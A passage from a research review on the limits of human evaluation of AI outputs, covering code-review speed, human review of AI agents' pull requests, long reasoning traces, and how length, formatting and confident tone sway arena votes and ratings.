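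Some of the drop in defect density is arithmetic. Smart Bear also reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and more only when they had fewer than 150 lines to review. Conley, a developer who discussed the study on his blog, points out that a steady rate spreads the defects more thinly over a larger piece of code. If a reviewer spends an hour on a change and finds 15 defects, the density is 75 defects per thousand lines for a 200-line change and 15 for a 1,000-line one, even though she found defects at the same rate. Here the verification budget is measured in hours instead of claims. Conley found the steady rate itself suspicious, because he would expect it to depend on the code and the reviewer's experience.

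Older studies show a similar pattern for speed. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises code inspections by Basili and Perricone and by Russell. The last column below is the inspection speed multiplied by the share of lines in which inspectors found errors.

| Study | Lines per hour | Lines with an error found | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
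| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

Russell's fastest inspectors found about as many errors an hour as his slowest, but far fewer per line. At these rates, inspectors would find about 28 errors in a 750-line program in five hours and six in one. Hurrying therefore leaves more errors in the code even if inspectors stay just as alert. At 150 lines an hour, the number of errors found also differs threefold between the two studies, so the type of code, or what the inspectors counted as an error, probably matters as much as speed.

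Most of these studies did not randomize the size or speed of reviews. Reviewers may slow down for tricky code, which has more defects, and rush through a change that renames one variable in a thousand places. Either habit would make small, slow reviews look more effective than they are.

Smart Bear also had a product to sell, and its article leaves out the statistical methods and controls. It interprets low defect density inconsistently. Reviewers found hardly any defects when authors had annotated their code beforehand, and Smart Bear concluded that the authors had already fixed their own mistakes. It reached this conclusion after reading 300 of those reviews, which is a reasonable check. But it attributed low density in large reviews to reviewers missing defects, and the article mentions no similar check.

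*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides better evidence. It analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record how they work and review their own code. The study measured the share of defects that a review removed, which doesn't automatically shrink as a program grows, and controlled for the developer's ability. Review speed still mattered, and developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. At that speed, a 1,000-line program would take at least five hours, and the ten minutes per program that Wen and colleagues gave their raters would cover about 33 lines. But the developers chose their own speed, and they already knew the code because they had written it.

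*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled experiment on whether splitting a large change into coherent parts helps reviewers. Reviewers who got the parts reported fewer false problems and looked up more of the surrounding code, but they found no more defects. This would be expected if reviewers have a fixed amount of time, since splitting a change doesn't reduce the amount of code to read. The result also suggests that showing raters a long program in pieces wouldn't help much unless they also got more time.

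Many software teams limit the size of changes. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), Google's guidance is that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, and the Linux kernel caps changes to its stable releases at 100 lines. A reviewer on such a team can send back a change that is too big, but a rater usually has to judge whatever the model wrote.

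### Errors that depend on code elsewhere

How widely a code change spreads may matter more than its length. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews of Google's Chromium OS that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Nine factors differed between the two groups, and the best predictor was the number of directories (folders of code) the change touched. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when the change touched more directories.

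Reviewers caught more of these defects when they took longer and when they had often reviewed the same file, but fewer the more reviews they had done overall. Knowing the surrounding code seems to help more than general experience, although the busiest reviewers may also have had less time for each review. Raters are at a disadvantage because they often see a program only once.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research showing that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a code change, as the raters in PreferRead did with the later parts of a response. It also cites a finding that 75% of the defects reported in code reviews concern maintainability, not whether the code works. Defect counts from software teams are therefore only a rough guide to whether a rater would notice that a program gives the wrong output.

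### How people review AI-written changes

AI coding agents, which write and edit code with little supervision, now propose many changes to public projects on GitHub. Each proposal is a pull request, which someone on the project can review, discuss and merge. Several studies, including *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), have compared agents' pull requests with those written by people.

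| Share of pull requests | Written by agents | Written by people | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83.8% | 91.0% | *On the Use of Agentic Coding* |
| Got no review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% | *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* |
| Got over 20 comments per 1,000 changed lines | 27.8% | 34.5% | *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* |
| Merged with no human review (average across projects) | 34.5% | 30.5% | *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* |

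Human review looks even rarer in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% showed some sign of a human taking part. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. More than a quarter of the human comments gave instructions to the agent instead of assessing the code.

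A pull request without comments may still have been read. GitHub doesn't record reading, and the developer who used the agent may have checked the code before submitting it. People's own pull requests also often go in without a human review, and the gap is only four percentage points. The lack of comments probably comes largely from how open-source projects work, with AI adding a little to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents' code changes get through review faster than people's. Agents' changes were substantially faster in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, but took about as long as people's in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), they merged faster and received more comments on average, but both differences were negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations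 in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code.

The comment figures could all be right, because a few long exchanges can make the average high even if half of the agents' changes get no comments. Time to merge is a poor guide to review effort because it includes the hours when nobody was looking, so a change that merges after three hours may have had two minutes of attention.

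*On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that 54.9% of the agents' merged changes were accepted exactly as first submitted, a rate similar to that for people's changes. The researchers think this suggests that the code was adequate and that reviewers had a basic level of trust in it. The same result could also occur if reviewers barely looked at the code. None of these studies counted the defects that reviewers let through, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could trace later bug fixes back to the changes that caused them, then compare closely reviewed changes with similar ones that weren't.

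### What a reader of a reasoning trace sees

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, had Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, write 6,000 reasoning traces for 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The traces averaged about 9,200 words each, which would take 39 minutes to read at the average adult speed.

Much of a trace can be repetition. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives examples from a very small model. Given the equation x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, the model found two candidates, 1 and 5, and correctly rejected 1. It then rechecked that rejection and solved the equation by a second method, with the same result. On a problem about dog walkers, it kept restating the question and arriving at x = 0, which the question had ruled out. One very long trace broke down into disconnected words.

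A reader can't safely skip the repetition, because a repeated claim may have changed. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe a trace about a baseball player's 1977 statistics. The model first gave figures from memory and wrote that it wasn't sure of them. Later steps repeated the figures as fact, with no new evidence. A rater who started at those steps would have had no reason to doubt them. A rater who stops at the first error may instead reject a trace that later corrects it.

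Chen and colleagues also ran an online survey in which nine experienced users of reasoning models had to understand a trace that contained errors, find the wrong steps and explain what had caused them. Several complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four said they couldn't connect its conclusions to the steps that supported them. To check a step, people searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

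They also disagreed about where to look. One first checked whether the plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Two raters could therefore read different parts of the same trace and reach opposite verdicts, even if each judged their part correctly.

The study had nine participants, all aged 21 to 31, which is too few to tell how common each habit is. It also doesn't report how many of the errors the participants found, so it is evidence that people find traces hard to check, but not of how often they miss errors.

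### Labelling traces section by section

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had raters judge every part of a trace. Their dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces from three reasoning models on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, or roughly 3,300 words.

Software first picked out traces that probably contained errors. GPT-4 then divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, with one subtask per section. Raters checked the question and the final answer before going through the sections in order. For each section, they recorded whether it tried a new approach, helped reach the right answer, contained an error, or reconsidered earlier work. If they found an error, they had to mark the step where it began, explain it, and write a correction.

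Asking raters to correct steps makes careless work harder, because nobody can correct a step without understanding it. But marking a section as correct takes no writing, so a tired rater can still do that without checking it.

The 74 raters had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry or biology. Three of them labelled each trace, two more people reviewed the labels, and five specialists made spot checks. The researchers also gave some of the same traces to different groups of raters and required revisions when the labels were too inconsistent. But they don't publish the consistency rate they calculated, so readers can't tell how often raters agreed about a section.

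Pay may have been too low. Labelling cost about $15 per item on average. If the three raters and two reviewers split that equally, each received $3 per trace. A trace takes about 14 minutes just to read, so they would have earned less than $13 an hour even without counting the time spent labelling.

The raters judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 68% of the model's attempts to reconsider its work useless. A reader would have to read the trace to know which parts to skip.

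Even careful raters can disagree about what counts as an error. Chen and colleagues had ten highly educated raters relabel 13 DeltaBench traces sentence by sentence. The new labels included mistakes that the model later corrected, which the original labels leave out. The raters resolved disagreements by discussion, and one of the researchers made the final decision.

### Whether longer reasoning is more careful reasoning

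A rater who can't read 9,000 words may assume, as a shortcut, that a longer trace reflects more careful work. Yi and colleagues tested how length relates to correctness in two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1 model. They generated ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in the smaller model and 5,910 in the larger. That is about 4,000 extra words, or 17 minutes of reading. Since the problem was the same, its difficulty can't explain the gap. At least for these models, a rater who preferred the longer trace would tend to choose the wrong answer.

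A likely reason is that a model usually stops soon after it finds an answer that holds up, and otherwise keeps trying until it gives up or reaches its length limit. If so, a few very long traces could account for much of the average gap in length, and length would be a much weaker clue to correctness when two traces differ by only a few hundred words.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that longer traces from Qwen3-8B were also more often wrong. Discarding every trace over 12,000 words raised accuracy from 73% to 81% on the 2024 problems and from 65% to 72% on the 2025 ones. But always preferring short traces would also be a mistake. A limit of 8,000 words discarded 61.5% of the 2025 traces, although only 35.5% of all the 2025 traces were wrong, so it must have discarded many correct ones.

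Where a model reverses its reasoning seems to be a better sign of whether a trace is right than the trace's length. On the 2024 problems, the first clear reversal typically came after about 2,000 words in right traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more reversals near the end, where they made up 21–25% of the lines in the last twentieth of the trace, compared with 4–5% in right traces. The same broad pattern appeared with 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

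A rater who reads only the opening would therefore mostly see harmless corrections. If she has only two minutes, reading the end of the trace is probably more useful. However, the researchers developed the signal for stopping a model early, so it is untested as advice for human readers. The model itself also labelled the reversals, and people might not recognise the same ones.

### Accuracy on full traces

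None of these studies measured how many errors people find when they read a whole trace. DeltaBench treats its raters' labels as the correct answers, so it can't show how often the raters were wrong. Yi and colleagues used a model to sort the lines of their traces because, they say, long traces are hard for people to read. The closest measurements are people's verdicts on whole answers and programs, such as those in Wen and colleagues' study. These verdicts show how often people accept a wrong answer or program, but not whether people could have found the faulty step.

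This would be harder to measure than for factual answers. A researcher can change a date in a biography without changing any other sentence. But if she changes a number in step 12 of a trace, it will no longer match step 13, which gives readers an extra clue to the error. She could have the model continue from the altered step, but it might then correct the mistake.

Using mistakes that models made on their own avoids both problems. Researchers could take DeltaBench traces in which all three original raters marked the same error, mix them with traces that have no known errors, and give them to new raters with the same qualifications. Some raters would have 15 minutes per trace and others an hour. This design would probably overestimate raters' accuracy, since errors that three people have already found are likely to be easier to spot.

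## Length, formatting and confident tone as shortcuts in votes

A rater could save effort by voting on cues that are easy to notice, such as length, headings, bold text and a confident tone. Analysts of several arenas have found that votes favour such cues. It is much less certain that this happens because voters skim, since a longer and better organised answer is often the better one.

### Estimating the pull of a cue

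The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the strengths of the two models and nothing else. In 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added presentation to the model in *Does style matter?*. The chance that model A's response wins becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four d's are the differences between the responses in length, headers, bold text and lists, each measured in standard deviations, and each γ is the weight of the corresponding cue. Fitting the formula to recorded votes gives all the β's and γ's together. Ranking the models by β alone then estimates where they would stand if their responses had matched on these four cues. LMSYS calls this method style control.

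LMSYS estimated that, with formatting equal, a response one standard deviation longer than the other gains 0.249 in log-odds of winning the vote. If the two models are equally strong, the longer response wins 56% of the time. If the model with the longer response is slightly weaker and would win only 45% of votes between responses that looked alike, the extra length raises its win rate to 51%. On the Elo-style scale that arenas use, one standard deviation of length is worth about 43 points.

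LMSYS measured the difference in length between two responses relative to their combined length. A 20-token difference is therefore large between responses of 20 and 40 tokens but negligible between responses of 500 and 520.

A model that always writes long answers doesn't by itself raise the weight for length, because its strength term can account for a constant habit. The weight comes mostly from how votes change when the same model writes more for one prompt than for another. But a model may also write more when it knows more about the topic, and the formula has no term for that.

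### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

Compar:IA is an arena run by the French government, where visitors compare two unnamed models side by side. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from it, leaving out ties. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers compared 116 models and measured only the text on the screen when the person voted.

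The table gives the change in a response's odds of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead on a cue.

| Cue | Fitted alone | With the other formatting cues | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
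| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses about 127,000 votes, because some responses lacked a language measure. The formatting figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, so a cue fitted alone picks up some of the others' effects. Zilinskas and colleagues call bold text and vocabulary variety the two most stable cues, although the figure for bold fell by more than half. An 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an evenly matched contest from 50% to only 52.6%.

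Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. Voters can't see it from the layout, so its strength as a predictor of votes suggests that they don't go by looks alone. It is weaker evidence that they read to the end, because someone who reads a single paragraph will also notice repetitive writing. The measure may also partly reflect specialised terms.

Length mattered far more among shorter answers (+44.6%) than among longer ones (+6.3%). This fits the idea that length is a proxy for completeness, since very short answers often leave something out and long ones rarely do. It also fits the idea that voters only glance at the answers and can't tell 900 words from 1,200.

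One kind of satisficing described in the survey literature is settling for the first acceptable answer. Voters as a group didn't do this, since the response in first position won 49.94% of the time. Some could still have favoured the first position and an equal number the second.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. With all the cues in the formula, its estimated effect on votes was +15.8% when people voted after one question and +3.1% after several, while the effect of vocabulary variety barely changed. People who have seen a model follow instructions and respond to corrections may rely less on surface cues. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may also arise because those who continue are more interested.

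### Whether adjustment brings rankings closer to ability

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Compar:IA's live leaderboard applies its own style control by default. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with the control on and 47th with it off, while Mistral Medium ranked 28th with it on and 2nd with it off. The adjusted order isn't necessarily more accurate just because many people would find it more believable.

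Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether formatting is only a bias in votes by comparing the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If it were, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to those benchmarks. Instead, the rank correlation fell with each adjustment. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. For 32 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlations were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664.

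Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though never by a statistically clear margin. The full adjustment lowered it on six. The full adjustment therefore seems likely to discard some information about ability, probably because better models write fuller answers. But the overlap was only 10 to 38 models, and the Epoch comparison doesn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The benchmarks also test mathematics, science and programming, and results in those subjects are a poor guide to which model writes the better recipe or cover letter.

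### The same adjustment on other leaderboards

In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, length mattered much more than formatting. When the formula included all four cues, the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When length was left out, the weight for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from length. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

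Bold text has more weight in the French votes than in the LMSYS votes, and length has less. Part of the reason may be that Zilinskas and colleagues measured the plain difference in length and LMSYS the relative one, so the weights aren't directly comparable. The voters, language and models also differed.

In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone to the formula in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, and the weight for emoji was close to zero. Responses that a model classified as very positive beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After adjustment the weights for tone were small, which suggests that much of this advantage came from other qualities of the models that write cheerfully, or from the length of their responses.

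The leaderboard, now called Arena, still publishes style-controlled rankings. In July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the style-controlled and raw rankings in its public dataset with the French rankings.

Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat application. According to *SEAL Showdown* (2025), users occasionally see a second model's answer next to the one from the model they are using, and choose between them. A response that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Two thousand tokens is around 1,500 words, or more than six minutes of reading at the average adult speed. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect which models write at length.

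Scale's formula includes loading time as well as length and formatting. Users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load, and Scale suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, loading time would be a clearer shortcut than length or formatting, because a delay contains no information that a reader could check. However, slower models may also write better answers, and Scale accepts that its formula may leave out other differences.

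After controlling for formatting, length and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale had noticed that o3 often sent plain text with no formatting. With all three controls, o3 stayed ninth.

### Changing the tone of an answer

All these results come from votes on responses that differed in many ways at once. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to changing only the cue. They asked five models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different instructions. One instruction was to answer cautiously, as if the model didn't know the subject, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who didn't see the instructions, marked which kinds of error each response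 contained. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses for each kind of error themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers thought a model's responses were most accurate when it was told to sound authoritative, but researchers thought those responses were the least accurate. With that instruction, the workers marked fewer than a tenth as many responses inaccurate as the researchers did. The proportion was about a fifth when the model had no instruction about tone and more than half when it was told to be cautious.

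The percentages are imprecise. The 300 checked responses covered five instructions, so each percentage rests on about 60 responses at most and could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They say they combined four workers' marks by taking the most common answer, which hides an error that only one of the four noticed, so single workers may have missed fewer errors than the table suggests. Even so, the gap between the cautious and the authoritative responses is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

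The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious responses were usually shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% of responses written without an instruction. The researchers left refusals out of the comparison.

The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses and look for seven kinds of error in each response. They can't have checked many facts, and someone who hasn't checked a claim must judge it mostly by how it sounds. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of low effort, the pressure of a flat fee and ignorance of the subject.

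The workers were not clicking at random, though. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers planted responses written for a different prompt, and workers rated them below the other response more than 97% of the time. Workers also marked the planted responses as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a claim less true. Hosking and colleagues think people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

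More assertive responses got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation doesn't establish whether sounding confident raises the score or better answers sound more confident. Raters also preferred longer responses, but only until they became repetitive.

The experiment used 2023 models and tested tone and complexity, not length or formatting. The closest test of length is the earlier experiment in which longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Both results fit the idea that people use presentation to judge things they haven't checked.

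### Do arena voters skim?

Surge AI, which sells expert ratings, believes that arena votes are mostly worthless. It claims that visitors to LMArena skim for two seconds and click on whichever answer looks better, which lets developers climb the leaderboard with length, bold text and emoji. Surge checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer claimed that a nine-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is nearly twice as large.

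Surge AI offers no evidence for its two-second figure, and an average reader gets through about eight words in that time. In a later post launching its own expert-rated leaderboard, the company made a much milder complaint, that voters choose in the two seconds after they read the answer.

The 52% is also hard to interpret. Surge doesn't explain how it picked the votes, who reviewed them, or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. Some disagreement is normal, since two raters of the same pair in PreferRead differed about 38% of the time. Arena voters can also declare a tie, which gives a reviewer one more way to disagree. Surge's examples show that false answers sometimes win, but the voter in the cake-pan case may have read both answers in full and not done the arithmetic.

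Surge depends on companies paying for expert ratings, so it has a reason to belittle free ones. Arena has money at stake too, and reports more than 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million (Arena, 2026).

In its account of style control, LMSYS notes that a response explaining its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, so a preference for length doesn't show that voters are careless. Zilinskas and colleagues make a similar point about formatting, citing a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. A careful reader could reasonably prefer a well-organised answer because it is easier to use.

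The French data also contradict the strongest version of Surge's claim, that voters go only by length and formatting. After full adjustment for those cues, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.635 with the Epoch index, so the votes must contain information about ability that the measured cues don't capture. The correlation doesn't show how many voters read carefully, though. A careful minority could produce all of it, because random votes don't change the order of the models and the adjustment removes the effect of the visible cues.

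Surge's claim is most plausible for long answers and for facts that take effort to check, where Hosking and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect. For short answers on everyday topics, a voter who reads quickly and likes a clear layout probably makes a reasonable choice.

An experiment could settle much of this. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. An arena could show a random half of its visitors a response as the model wrote it, and the other half the same words without headers, bold text or lists. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would come from the formatting. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 votes in each group, a small number for an arena with 82 million.

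That test would measure how much formatting affects votes, but not whether voters had skimmed. To check for skimming, the researchers would need to plant a false claim in some of the responses. Good formatting should make voters reject the faulty response more often if it helps them read, and accept it more often if they rely on it instead of reading. The researchers could also check scrolling records and voting times, because formatting used as a shortcut should have the most influence on people who voted faster than they could have read.

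Length needs a different comparison, because changing an answer's length also changes its words. One group could see the original answer, another the same answer padded with repetition, and a third the answer with useful detail added. Voters who care about completeness should favor only the version with added detail, while voters who go by length should favor both longer versions.

### From votes to longer answers

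A reward model learns whatever predicts the votes it trains on, and length and formatting are easier to detect than a false date. If it learned LMSYS's weight for length exactly, it would give an extra 0.25 to a response one standard deviation longer than another. In the earlier example, where raters check five claims and flip a coin if they find no false one, removing both false claims from an 80-claim response was worth 0.24. Training would reward the two changes about equally, and writing more is much easier than getting every fact right.

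This comparison attributes the whole weight for length to length itself, although part of it probably reflects real quality. Training could also make the problem worse than it appears in the votes. Hosking's raters liked length only up to a point, but a reward model that had learned a linear relationship would keep rewarding extra words beyond that point.

Hosking and colleagues found early signs of the same process with tone. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, trained on preference scores by a different method. The researchers, two of whom worked at Cohere, call this finding preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

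In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but barely improved its performance on other tasks. The model had therefore learned something specific to the arena, which could equally have been voters' taste in presentation or the kinds of question that visitors ask.

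Developers can also fit a model to voters' habits without training on any votes, by testing several versions and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased versions that Meta tested on the arena before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. They tried the method by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap was within the margin of error, so picking the higher scorer would have rewarded luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and picking the higher scorer there could also have rewarded a style voters liked. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

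An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the best-known case of a model tuned for the arena, reached second place, according to Surge. LMArena later released more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta described it as a chat-optimised version, one of several it was trying out, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

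The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd, according to a post on X that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That is thirty places below the experimental version, which also dropped when LMArena adjusted for style and tone. Both facts suggest that presentation accounted for much of the experimental version's higher rank. But tuning a model for conversation can also make it better at conversation, and these reports don't describe how Meta tuned it.

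Since July 2026, Arena has offered automatic rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. If voters favour bold text or longer answers, these reward models have probably learned to do the same. Arena could test for a formatting bias without new votes by scoring the same answers with and without their formatting.

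## Giving the same rating on every attribute

One way to stop a reward model from confusing length with quality is to have raters score the two separately. In *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA had contractors score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They hoped models trained on these scores would be less likely to prefer a response just because it was long. That only works if raters judge each attribute separately. A rater in a hurry can decide a response deserves a 3 and click 3 five times, which is called straightlining.

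### Who straightlines in surveys

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, looked for identical ratings in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers asked 468 people how important it was for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty, good manners and self-control. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating on a five-point scale, and another 11% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

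Less educated people straightlined more. The average variance of a person's 13 ratings was 0.32 among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates. Parents presumably care more about the topic, but their ratings varied no more than other people's, so personal importance seems to have made no difference here either. Roberts and her colleagues found mixed results when they counted later studies of straightlining.

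Straightlining also changed what the survey seemed to show about people's values. When people have to rank the qualities, those who value obedience and good manners tend to value independent judgment less. In the ratings, the correlation between the two sets of values was only −0.12. It strengthened to −0.47 when Krosnick and Alwin dropped everyone who had rated at least eight qualities the same. But dropping them removed more than 40% of the sample, including anyone who really thought most of the qualities were equally important. It was also more likely to keep people who rated one set of qualities high and the other low, because their ratings vary the most, so the procedure produced part of the change.

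Layout could also matter, because a rater can run the mouse down one column of a grid but can't do so when questions appear one at a time. Celino and Re Calegari (2020), in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, compared an ordinary web questionnaire with two chat versions, using 100 people for each. They scored how varied each person's answers were, with 0 meaning all the same. The average was 0.65 for the ordinary form, 0.62 for a formally worded chat and 0.68 for an informal one.

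They suspect the formal chat did worse because it kept the answer buttons at the bottom of the page, where people could click repeatedly without moving the mouse. The informal chat presumably had its buttons there too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, it suggests that splitting up a grid may not help much if the same answer stays under the cursor.

### Measuring it

Suppose a rater gives a response k scores, one for each attribute. Three simple measures describe how much they vary:

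- **Share of identical scores:** the number of attributes with the rater's most common score for that response, divided by k. It is 1 when all the scores are the same.
- **Within-rater standard deviation:** √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² / k), where xⱼ is the score for attribute j and x̄ is the average of the k scores. It is 0 when all the scores are the same.
- **Index of differentiation:** 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of attributes with score i. This is the chance that two scores drawn at random, with replacement, are different. With five attributes it runs from 0 to 0.8.

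Krosnick and Alwin used the variance first and added the index in a footnote. The variance is highest when half the ratings are at the top of the scale and half at the bottom, even though such ratings only divide the attributes into two groups.

The table shows two invented raters, Ruth and Tom, scoring six responses from 1 to 5. The scores are in the order helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity.

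| Response | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 4, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 4, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |

For response 1, Ruth's most common score is 4, which she gave to two attributes out of five, so the share is 0.4. Her average is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 1.02. The index is 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72. Averaging over the six responses gives these results:

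| Measure | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identical scores | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Within-rater standard deviation | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| Index of differentiation | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Tom could be right about some of these responses, since a response can deserve the same score on every attribute. His scores look suspicious because Ruth's scores for the same responses vary so much from one attribute to another.

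The share of identical scores works badly on fine scales. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which people used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them. Only 33 of 1,396 people gave all seven exactly the same rating. Someone who dragged every slider to about 90 would not be among the 33, but their ratings would have a very low standard deviation.

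### Why copied scores look reliable

Researchers often check a set of scores with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the scores move together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σvⱼ / v_T)

Here vⱼ is the variance of the scores for attribute j across responses, and v_T is the variance of the total score. If a rater gives each response the same score on all k attributes, each attribute has the same variance v and the total has variance k²v. Alpha is then k / (k − 1) × (1 − 1/k) = 1, as long as the score differs between some responses.

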